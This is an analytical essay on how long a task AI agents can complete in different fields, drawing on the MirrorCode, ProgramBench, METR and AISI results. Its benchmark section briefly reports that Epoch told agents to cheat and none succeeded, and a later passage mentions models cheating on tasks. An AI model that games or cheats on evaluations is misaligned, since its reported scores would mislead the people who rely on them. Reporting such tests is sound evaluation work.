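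These runs are weak evidence for a horizon in METR's sense, which requires agents to finish tasks that humans have been timed on. Twelve months of work on a three-year project is a third of it, and three months on a 30-year project is less than 1%. Greenblatt did not name the projects, so nobody else can check his estimates. He also spent an hour or two writing guidance, reminded the agents of their priorities, and told them to continue when they stopped too early. The runs do show that agents could keep adding useful work for far longer than a day, as we would expect from the repair loop.

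Greenblatt gave the same system a problem in AI research where results were easy to check but people had already optimized the solution heavily. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding promising ideas, which tests can't supply, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. For a similar reason, Greenblatt expects less from the loop on software that depends on clever algorithms or on many processes running at once, which is hard to improve one piece at a time.

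In one public demonstration, Anthropic set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work in parallel on a C compiler, a program that translates source code written in C into instructions a processor can execute. According to ITdaily's *Team of AI Agents Builds an (Almost) Autonomous, (Almost) Perfectly Functioning C Compiler*, the result could handle large projects, including the kernel of the Linux operating system. A compiler suits the loop well because there is so much existing software to test it on, and a failure such as a compiled kernel that doesn't run shows that something is wrong.

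Greenblatt also believes that progress on these tasks is already superexponential, meaning that each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the one before. The model shows how this could happen. If d rose by 0.1 every quarter, starting from 0.5, the horizon would go from about 140 steps to 170, 230, 350 and 690, and one quarter later it would have no limit. But d may not rise in a straight line. If developers instead halved the missed share at regular intervals, the horizon would double at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. Greenblatt infers the acceleration from demonstrations, not from a series of measured horizons, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is true, the horizon is growing faster on these tasks than on METR's suite, and the gap between them will widen.

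His forecasts also show a limit of the simple model. For the end of 2026 he expected a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. With constant p and d, the 50% horizon would be about 6.6 times as long as the 90% horizon, but even one working year is about 50 times as long as one working week. The share of errors that agents catch must therefore vary a great deal from task to task, so that they complete some enormous projects and fail at some small ones. A 50% horizon for "easily checked software" would then depend heavily on the choice of projects.

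### MirrorCode

A more systematic test, *MirrorCode*, appeared in June 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, developed the benchmark with METR. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, programming language interpreters, and cryptography and compression software.

The agent gets the original program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but not read. It also gets some of the tests and a tool for running them on the program it writes, with no limit on the number of runs. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and Epoch AI hides 34% of them on average. An attempt succeeds only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, including the hidden ones. The hidden tests prevent an agent from passing by storing a list of expected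 answers.

Epoch took other precautions against cheating. The agent has no internet access, and Epoch scores each submission on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so the submission can't call it. In another trial, Epoch told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded.

In the original experiments, each attempt had a budget of a billion tokens, or more for the largest programs, and no time limit. One run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. For its public leaderboard, Epoch uses the 15 medium and large programs, asks for each in two programming languages, and allows every attempt up to 10 billion tokens and seven days.

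In the best-documented result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the agent was 6 to 49 times faster and cost $0.37 to $3.14 per hour of human work replaced. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command for editing dates. This is a failure under the strict rule, but Epoch reasonably treats it as nearly perfect.

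Clark relays the overall results in *Import AI 466*. At least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and the best run passed over 99% of tests for four more. No model reached 99% on the remaining four. Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code, so size alone did not decide the outcome. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

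Getting one perfect run in many attempts is easier than succeeding on a typical one, just as pass@256 is higher than pass@1. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a 56% solve rate for Opus 4.7, the leading model at the time. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* noted that every model still failed on the most complex programs.

Because the original programs are open source, the models had probably seen their code in training. Epoch screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on others where there were signs. Recall is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though Epoch acknowledges that it could have contributed. A model could also benefit from having read about a program's design without being able to reproduce its code. The failures on programs with signs of memorization are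 weaker evidence against recall than they seem, since the best-known programs may also be the hardest to build.

MirrorCode is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate but does not confirm it. Epoch estimates that gotree would take a human 80 to 680 hours, about 7 to 57 times METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, the previous model in the series. But gotree is only one program, and Epoch did not measure the human time.

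### Why a similar benchmark recorded no successes

A month earlier, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a very similar task and reported the opposite result. No model completely rebuilt any of the 200 programs. Opus 4.7, the best of the nine, passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Original program | Can be run, not read | Can be run, not read |
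| Tests the agent can use | About two thirds | None |
| Limit per attempt | 7 days and 10 billion tokens (leaderboard) | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Cost | $251 for gotree, $2,600 for one of the largest | $0.03 to $27 on average, depending on the model |
| Reasoning effort | High where available | Each vendor's default |
| Standard for success | Every test passes | Every test passes |

The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because Opus 4.7 was tested on both benchmarks. Size alone doesn't explain it either. ProgramBench includes very large programs, such as the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite, but its median program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree. The strict standard applies to both benchmarks, although it is hard to meet. If the tests were independent, a program with a 99.9% chance of passing each one would pass all 770 tests for a typical ProgramBench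 program only 46% of the time.

Some ProgramBench tasks may be unfair. The forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* says the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, cover two commands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 programs and reported no such case, so either the audit missed seqtk or the two sides disagree about what counts as documentation. Unfair tests could keep many programs from passing every test. But they can't easily explain why Opus 4.7 hardly ever passed even 95% of the tests, since a good program could still do that if a few tests out of 770 were impossible.

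A longer time limit would rarely have helped, because agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs and almost never used all the time or steps available. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, about one sixty-sixth of the cost of its gotree run. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands, wrote nearly all of its code in one go, and in 39.5% of runs never changed a file after creating it.

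The most likely explanation is that the agents had no failing tests to show that they weren't finished. In MirrorCode, an agent that submits early can see which tests still fail. In ProgramBench, it would have had to find the failures itself by running its program and the original on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The agents were given the original for this purpose, and the four models that Yang and colleagues examined closely spent about a quarter to a third of their steps trying it out. A source of correct answers was evidently not enough to raise d. An agent also has to turn that source into tests and keep using them.

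Greater reasoning effort may also explain some of the progress. On 12 May 2026 Lieret (2026), a co-author of ProgramBench, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task at both "high" and "xhigh" effort, once in C and once in Python. So at least one task is possible under the original rules, and a stronger model that reasons for longer makes some progress without visible tests. A later score for Claude Fable 5 is hard to use as evidence, because *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards had a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, meaning they routed runs to a weaker model.

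A fairly inexpensive experiment could directly measure how much ready-made checks help agents. The critique of ProgramBench proposes giving agents feedback from some of the tests. Researchers could show agents two thirds of the tests, score them on the remaining third, and compare the results with those the same models achieved on the same budgets without this feedback.

### Catching errors or dividing the work

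One reply to Greenblatt's post argues that these projects go well for a different reason: they are easy to split into small jobs that need little knowledge of the whole. Someone who joins a rebuilding project can pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, write the missing piece, and use the other tests to check that nothing else has broken. A large team of engineers who each stayed for a few days could finish the program this way. They would probably make many mistakes in behavior the tests didn't cover, and their code would be hard to maintain, which is roughly how the AI versions turn out too. Searching for security flaws is just as easy to divide, because different people can look in different places.

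On this view, the task is long mainly in the way a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are long. The reply suggests measuring the shortest time each worker would need to stay on the project if there were unlimited workers. Its guess for these tasks is a few days or a week, while Greenblatt's figures run to months or years.

Greenblatt largely agreed. He said his own system mostly works by dividing tasks up, and he thought it reasonably likely that the horizon under this definition was only a few days. He objected to allowing an unlimited supply of workers, because the AI runs he had in mind cost between 1% and 100% of what people would charge. He proposed a stricter version, in which each person works for a week before someone replaces them, and the team's total hours can't exceed about 100 times what the task would normally take. The low cost of the gotree run supports his objection,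 because the agent succeeded without using a huge amount of labor.

The two explanations overlap because the same tests catch errors and let a newcomer work on one part without understanding the rest. But the explanations predict different results on long, checkable tasks that can't be split. Agents should also manage these tasks if they succeed by catching their errors, but if they succeed because the work divides well, their horizon on these tasks should stay much closer to the one METR measures.

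Researchers could distinguish between them by changing how long each worker stays. Removing the visible tests wouldn't work, since agents would lose both benefits at once. Researchers could give a MirrorCode program to a relay of engineers who each work for one day and leave notes for the next, then compare their total hours with those of one engineer working alone. If the relay needed only slightly more hours, a one-day horizon would be enough for the program, however many weeks of work it contained. They could run the same test on agents by clearing everything except the code and notes every few hours. MirrorCode already does part of this. When a run exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, the software condenses the earlier part and the agent continues from that, so an agent on a 19-day run is in some ways a series of workers, each reading the previous one's notes.

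The other approach is to look for tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide, such as finding a faster algorithm for a problem with a clear speed test. Greenblatt's AI research problem is the nearest example. His agents made about a week's progress on it, compared with months on the software projects, as we would expect if the delegation explanation were right. But the problem also needed new ideas, and we can't tell from a single informal run whether the agents lacked ideas or a way to split up the work.

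## How task horizons differ from one field to another

If cheap checking helps models both in training and on the job, fields with good checks should have longer or faster-growing horizons than other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, made the first systematic comparison. It estimated horizons for science questions, mathematics, programming contests, computer use, video and driving, and compared them with the software trend METR had published four months earlier.

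### Turning published scores into horizons

METR ran almost no new tests. It chose nine existing benchmarks for which many leading models had published scores and for which it could estimate how long people need for the tasks. It used the same success curve as before, with an extra term for lucky guesses:

p = c + (1 − c) · σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here c is the chance of guessing the right answer, which is 1/4 on a four-option question and 1/1000 on the AIME mathematics competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. As before, h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the human time for the task and β is the slope.

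Where a benchmark gave results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope. Where only an overall percentage was available, it assumed a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce that percentage. This works well only if the tasks are about as long as the model's horizon. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person two minutes. A model that scores 40% has a horizon of 1.3 minutes if the slope is 0.6, or 0.8 minutes if the slope is 0.3. For a model that scores 90%, the same slopes give horizons of 25 minutes and more than five hours. When METR tried the method on its own suite, where it had better estimates for comparison, the results were off by less than a factor of two and usually by less than 25%.

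The estimates of how long tasks take people were often rough. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, he used 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard, based on how long they had typically taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For OSWorld, in which a model operates a desktop computer, METR took the length of recorded demonstrations and increased it, because people completed only 72% of the tasks.

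Errors in these human times can distort growth rates as well as levels. Kwa and colleagues saw this in their original paper when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes with times estimated by annotators. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about 6-fold on METR's tasks but 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The annotators had probably underestimated how long the easy tasks take. When engineers new to the code tried four fixes labeled as taking under 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Such underestimates make weak models' horizons look too short and later progress look too fast. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 143 days on METR's suite, so growth rates on two software benchmarks differed by a factor of two, possibly because of the human times alone.

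For driving, METR used a different method, based on how far Tesla owners using the company's Full Self-Driving software report travelling between disengagements, when the software stops driving and the person takes over. METR converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements come at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is 0.69 times the average time between them, so an average of 60 minutes gives a horizon of about 42 minutes. The earlier model of an agent that can't recover from errors uses the same formula.

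### Levels and growth rates in 2025

The levels and rates below come from METR. The last two columns apply Greenblatt's distinction between work a developer can score automatically and work an agent can check for itself.

| Field | Benchmarks | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Can a developer score it automatically? | Can the agent check its own work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months | Yes, by running the code | Often, by running the code |
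| Competition mathematics | MATH, mock AIME | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months | Yes, with an answer key | Partly, by reworking the solution |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months | Yes, with an answer key | Hardly |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | Similar | Yes, by inspecting the result | Partly, by looking at the screen |
| Driving | Tesla Full Self-Driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months | Partly, by counting disengagements | Only while a mistake can still be corrected |

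The top three rows support the claim that models do well where a developer can grade their work automatically. They give less support to the idea that the agent also needs checks it can run itself. The very hard multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond give a model nothing to run or test, yet the estimated horizon on GPQA Diamond was similar to the one for software. That estimate is shaky, though, because the strongest models did almost as well on the questions that took experts longest as on the quick ones, which leaves the curve without a clear 50% point.

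Computer use doesn't fit the claim well. A program can inspect the files and settings an agent leaves behind, so developers could train on such tasks much as they train on code. Yet the horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter than for code. At a doubling time of four months, that is a lag of nearly two years, which matches METR's estimate. METR considered poor tools as one explanation, since the OSWorld paper had reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures examined. But the gap was just as large on WebArena, where models can read the underlying structure of a web page as text.

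Driving is the only row with a clearly different growth rate. A horizon that doubles every 20 months grows about 1.5-fold in a year, compared with 8-fold for one that doubles every four months. A disengagement is a quick and fairly clear sign of failure, so a simple version of verifier's law would predict faster progress. Wei's other conditions help explain why progress is slow. An hour on the road gives little information about where the software went wrong, and a developer can't safely let a car crash thousands of times to learn from its mistakes. The data also cover only Tesla's product, so the trend may reflect that company as much as driving in general. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate a horizon.

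A task horizon is useful only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR concluded that a horizon would mean little for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a modest drop for a 30-fold increase in length. A question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it.

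Even for software, difficulty does not rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

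This complicates the comparison with computer use, because the gap between horizons of 2 and 100 minutes includes the whole easy stretch. Models may therefore have been closer to catching up than a 50-fold gap suggests. Growth could also slow once a model has passed that stretch. However, Nguyen and Fithian studied only software tasks, and nobody knows whether office tasks on a computer have the same easy stretch.

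### Computer use a year later

The original OSWorld soon became too easy to measure models' progress. By mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original tasks. In one workflow, an agent filing an expense claim has to follow a tutorial, find the right amounts in messy receipts, trace the orders through email and bank records, react to a message that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

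Opus 4.8 did best, but completed only 20.6% of the workflows, at a cost of about $72 each. It earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Each workflow has 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete it. If the checkpoints were independent, an agent would need to pass each one 97.5% of the time to complete half of the workflows.

METR's method for estimating a horizon from a single score gives rough figures for both benchmarks. With a slope of 0.6, the 83.5% score on the older benchmark implies a horizon of about 18 minutes, if we treat every task as two minutes long and adjust for human failures as METR did. The 20.6% score on the new benchmark implies about 20 minutes, if we treat every workflow as 1.6 hours long. Results by workflow length suggest a shorter horizon. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of workflows under 45 minutes, so their 50%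 horizons must be well below 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed a workflow longer than 163 minutes.

A computer-use horizon of 10 to 20 minutes would be 36 to 72 times shorter than METR's 12-hour estimate for the older Opus 4.6 on software. A year earlier, METR had put the gap at 40 to 100 times. Computer-use horizons therefore seem to have grown about as fast as software horizons while remaining much shorter. This evidence is weak because the calculation assumes the slope and METR's 12-hour estimate is very uncertain.

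But the reason for the gap seems to have changed. XLANG Lab reports that agents now handle individual clicks and commands well but fail because they forget constraints, miss new messages, guess when they should ask the user, and submit work without verifying it. The models examined spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. In the error-and-repair model, these agents have a low d, the share of errors they catch and fix.

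Computer use partly fits the claim about checking, because the agent can't run the program that grades each workflow, and no error message appears when an expense claim uses the amount from the wrong receipt. Greenblatt expected performance to drop most between work an agent can check and work that only the developer can score. His ordering doesn't explain why agents did well on the science questions, which they also had no such way to check. But those questions are short enough to answer in one go, so unnoticed errors have less opportunity to build up.

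### Cybersecurity and mathematics

Cybersecurity is closer to software, because an attack on a test system usually either works or doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the 80% horizon on such tasks. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI applied the same calculation to METR's software results and got 4.2 months. Leaving out any one model moved the cyber figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the doubling times in the two fields are hard to tell apart.

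AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. METR's range of 2 to 6 months across software, mathematics and science is only slightly wider than this revision within one field, so it doesn't show that any of those fields is progressing faster than the others.

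The cyber measure has its own limits. AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the cap models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI also runs simulated attacks on small corporate networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The networks had no active defenders, who would make the agent's mistakes more serious and make it harder for the agent to confirm that it had succeeded.

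For mathematics, METR suggested extending the series with FrontierMath, a set of problems with a much higher ceiling than other question-and-answer benchmarks. Scores on harder problems show progress that MATH and AIME no longer can. To convert those scores into time horizons, researchers would also have to estimate how long mathematicians need for each problem.

*Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, so they couldn't try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Their task horizon doubled about once a year, compared with every 89 to 196 days for METR's agents, depending on the start date. This slower growth is what we would expect if much of the recent growth came from models correcting themselves, but written reasoning also lets a model plan and keep track of intermediate results. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across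 task categories, but the researchers call these differences noisy because several categories contain few benchmarks.

### Messier tasks within software

Kwa and colleagues also compared tasks within their own suite, which differ in fewer ways than tasks from separate fields do. They rated the longer tasks on 16 features that real work often has and benchmarks usually lack, then added up the ratings to get a messiness score. The features included irreversible mistakes, limited resources and a situation that changes while the agent works. Two features concerned checking. One was that the scoring was not purely automatic, and the other was that the agent lacked a ready-made way to check its answer partway through.

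For tasks of a given length, each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. Near a 50% success rate, with a slope of 0.6, that has the same effect as making the task about 1.5 times longer. The average task in the suite scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each point kept having the same effect, a model's horizon on such work would be about 9 to 80 times shorter than on the average task, but the suite can't test this because none of its tasks scored above 8.

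Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both messier and tidier tasks. This suggests that the two groups differ in their success rates but improve at a similar pace. However, the tasks were mostly ones that a program could score and were only moderately messy. Work that nobody can grade automatically could still improve at a different pace.

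Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the 16 features partly because current models seemed to struggle with them, so the effect may be exaggerated. However, their reading of individual runs agrees with the ratings. Without tests or an answer-checking script, every model they examined often struggled to tell whether its solution was right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function, with a penalty for each query.

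### A direct test on METR's tasks

In 2026 a researcher used METR's task data to examine more directly which features make a task easy for AI. GPT-5.4 explored the environment of each of the longer tasks with the tools an agent would have, then rated the task on about 25 factors. Several described checking, such as whether the agent could learn its exact score easily and any number of times, or whether it received useful error messages. Others covered whether the task resembled common training tasks, needed new ideas, or could be handed from one worker to another. One combined factor was modeled on Greenblatt's category of easily checked software that needs few new ideas.

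The researcher then calculated how much better or worse models did than their horizon curves predicted, averaging the differences over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If a model's curve predicts that it will pass a four-hour task 70% of the time but it passes 90% of the time, the difference is 20 percentage points. Tasks that are easy to check should tend to show positive differences.

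They showed almost no such pattern. The three factors the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect went in the wrong direction. Only one factor in the wider set was barely significant, and only on one of three statistical measures. That factor was whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew.

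The researcher gives several reasons why the test could have missed a real effect, and does not conclude that checking is unimportant. A program can score all of METR's tasks, so they vary much less in checkability than work as a whole. Some of the factors were vaguely defined, and most allowed only a yes or no. The researcher checked only a limited number of GPT-5.4's ratings by hand. The human times are noisy, and a model that cheats on a task gets a zero even if it could have solved it honestly.

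Opus 4.6 also has less room to exceed its predicted success rate on easily checked tasks, because with a 12-hour horizon it should already pass most of METR's tasks more often than not.

A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how hard it is to predict what will make a task difficult. They took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents and gave the files meaningless names. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the o1 model's success rate rose from 34% to 50% because the new instructions no longer contained a misleading search term. A reasonable reviewer would have expected the new version to be harder for both people and the model.

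The null result is therefore evidence against the strong claim that checkability explains most of the variation even among software tasks. It provides little evidence about the difference between software and, for example, management. It also doesn't contradict Greenblatt's estimate of a 20-fold gap, because his easily checked projects were much larger than METR's tasks and were outside its suite.

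### Other differences between fields

The fields with the longest horizons have advantages besides cheap checking, including more public data. The web contains huge amounts of code and solved mathematics, but companies rarely publish complete records of office work. XLANG Lab found this shortage when it looked for realistic workflows, which often involve confidential data and private software. The public material was mostly introductory tutorials and isolated problems, so the lab's own trained annotators had to create about 90% of the tasks.

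Task horizons also differ because models interact with the work differently in each field. Programming takes place in text, which is what language models handle best. METR built its suite partly around this strength. Most of its tasks need no vision, and an agent can do all of them by editing text and running commands. Tools can also change a measured horizon even when the model stays the same. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for instance, lets agents on OSWorld 2.0 run commands directly as well as use the mouse and keyboard. If the agents complete longer workflows as a result, part of the earlier gap came from the tools.

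Commercial demand matters too. Developers have concentrated on software, as Rein pointed out, and programming tools bring in revenue that pays for more training. A field could lag simply because few companies have tried to train models for it. Data and investment don't guarantee fast growth, though. Tesla has a great deal of both, yet its driving horizon grew more slowly than any other that METR measured.

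Checkability is hardest to separate from how closely a task resembles what models practiced in training. The researcher behind the null result thought that this resemblance, and whether an agent can improve its work in small steps, best explained uneven performance on METR's tasks. METR suggested that agents do well on MirrorCode because the tasks have a precise specification that can be checked, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both. But developers often choose those training tasks because they can grade them automatically. Resemblance to training is therefore partly a result of checkability, and holding it constant in an analysis would hide some of checkability's effect.

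### Why benchmarks miss hard-to-check work

Measuring a horizon trend requires grading many attempts. Running 14 models eight times each on 228 tasks produces about 25,500 attempts, which is manageable if a program scores them. Grading that many would be impossible in drug development. A researcher interviewed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that proving a new drug works can take months or years in the laboratory.

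METR acknowledges that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It thinks people may also tend to build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress in the following months, since a test on which every model scores zero for years attracts little interest. This would further tilt the choice of benchmarks toward fast-moving fields.

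METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it had almost no data on the fields where such a slowdown would be most likely. Task horizons in software, mathematics and cybersecurity have grown at similar rates, which shows that cheaply graded fields tend to improve together. None of these comparisons includes a field without cheap grading, so we can't tell from them how fast such a field improves. Measuring that means paying people to judge the work, as some newer studies of office and research tasks do.

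METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It did not know whether horizons on benchmarks and real work differ by a constant factor or grow at different rates. METR's benchmarks test hardly any of the main skills used in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

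## When code passes the tests but is not usable

Fields differ in many ways, including their data, tools and investment. Software allows a cleaner comparison because a program and a person can grade the same piece of code. The model, task and attempt stay the same, so any difference in the result comes from the grader.

### Eighteen tasks from two projects

METR made this comparison in August 2025 with an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR chose 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. For each task, the agent had to submit a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can merge or send back. METR ran each submission against tests that came with the human solution, which the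 agent had not seen.

The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's suite. With a slope of 0.6, that predicts 44% success on a 1.3-hour task. The real tasks were therefore about as hard as METR's usual ones when success meant only passing the tests.

METR then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. None was good enough, including the four that had passed every test.

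| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. Its function passed all 26 tests, and METR judged that it worked just like the human version. But the code was longer than necessary, didn't use a library function that already did part of the job, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

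The average repair time was 42 minutes for all 15 attempts and 26 minutes for those that passed the tests. Since 26 minutes is about a third of the average time a maintainer needed for a whole task, even code that nobody could merge may have saved a good deal of work. The repair times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and they leave out the time a maintainer would need for review.

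The study is also very small. Zero out of 15 is compatible with a true merge rate of up to about 18%, and only four of the attempts provide evidence about code that passes its tests. Both projects have stricter standards than most, and METR did little to adapt the agent to them.

### What maintainers would merge

In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) had maintainers themselves review AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 taken from open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests covering 95 of the problems. Five models wrote the code, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

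Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose code maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human solutions, in which case the 68% is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

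On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. LeadDev reports that maintainers would have rejected between half and two thirds of the code that passed the tests, depending on the model, compared with 32% of the human solutions.

METR made the study easier for the models by telling reviewers to ignore missing tests, which had been the most common fault in passing code in the earlier study. But it also gave each model only one try, while a human developer usually gets comments on a first version and can improve it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept.

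Whether the gap changed from one model generation to the next matters more for forecasting, but the study's evidence on this is much weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap grew for two of the projects and seemed to shrink for the third.

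Even if the merge rate really does rise more slowly than the test score, that would not mean that passing code was getting worse. If maintainers always accepted half of the code that passed, the merge rate would rise half as fast as the test score.

The reasons for rejection suggest that models were also improving at things the tests did not measure. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more code accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its attempts passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. But GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality, so newer models did not always write more acceptable code. The study includes no models from 2026.

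### How a stricter grader shortens the horizon

We can rearrange METR's success curve to turn a success rate into a horizon:

h = t · 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

Suppose that every task takes a person one hour, the slope β is 0.6, and a model's code passes the tests 60% of the time. The log-odds of success are 0.41, and dividing by β gives 0.68 doublings above one hour, so the 50% horizon is 96 minutes. If maintainers would merge only half of the passing code, the success rate falls to 30% and the horizon to 23 minutes, about a quarter of its previous length. Dividing the merge rate by a separate factor of 0.68, to allow for inconsistent reviewers, raises it to 44% and the horizon to 46 minutes. This removes about half of the difference between the two horizons, measured in doublings.

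Now suppose a better model passes the tests 90% of the time, and maintainers would still merge half of the passing code. Without the adjustment for reviewers, the horizons change as follows.

| | Passes the tests | Horizon by tests | Maintainers would merge | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 96 minutes | 30% | 23 minutes |
| Newer model | 90% | 12.7 hours | 45% | 48 minutes |

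The time horizon measured by tests has grown about eightfold, while the horizon measured by maintainers' acceptance has only doubled. If maintainers never accepted more than half of the passing code, the merge rate could not exceed 50%, and the maintainer horizon could not exceed one hour on these tasks. The two horizons can therefore grow at different rates even if the share of passing code that people can use stays the same.

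METR did a similar conversion with its real data.

| Model | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

METR puts the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly a factor of seven. That is 2.8 doublings, or a delay of about 11 months if horizons double every four months. METR does not mention adjusting these horizons for the maintainers' inconsistency, which may account for some of the difference.

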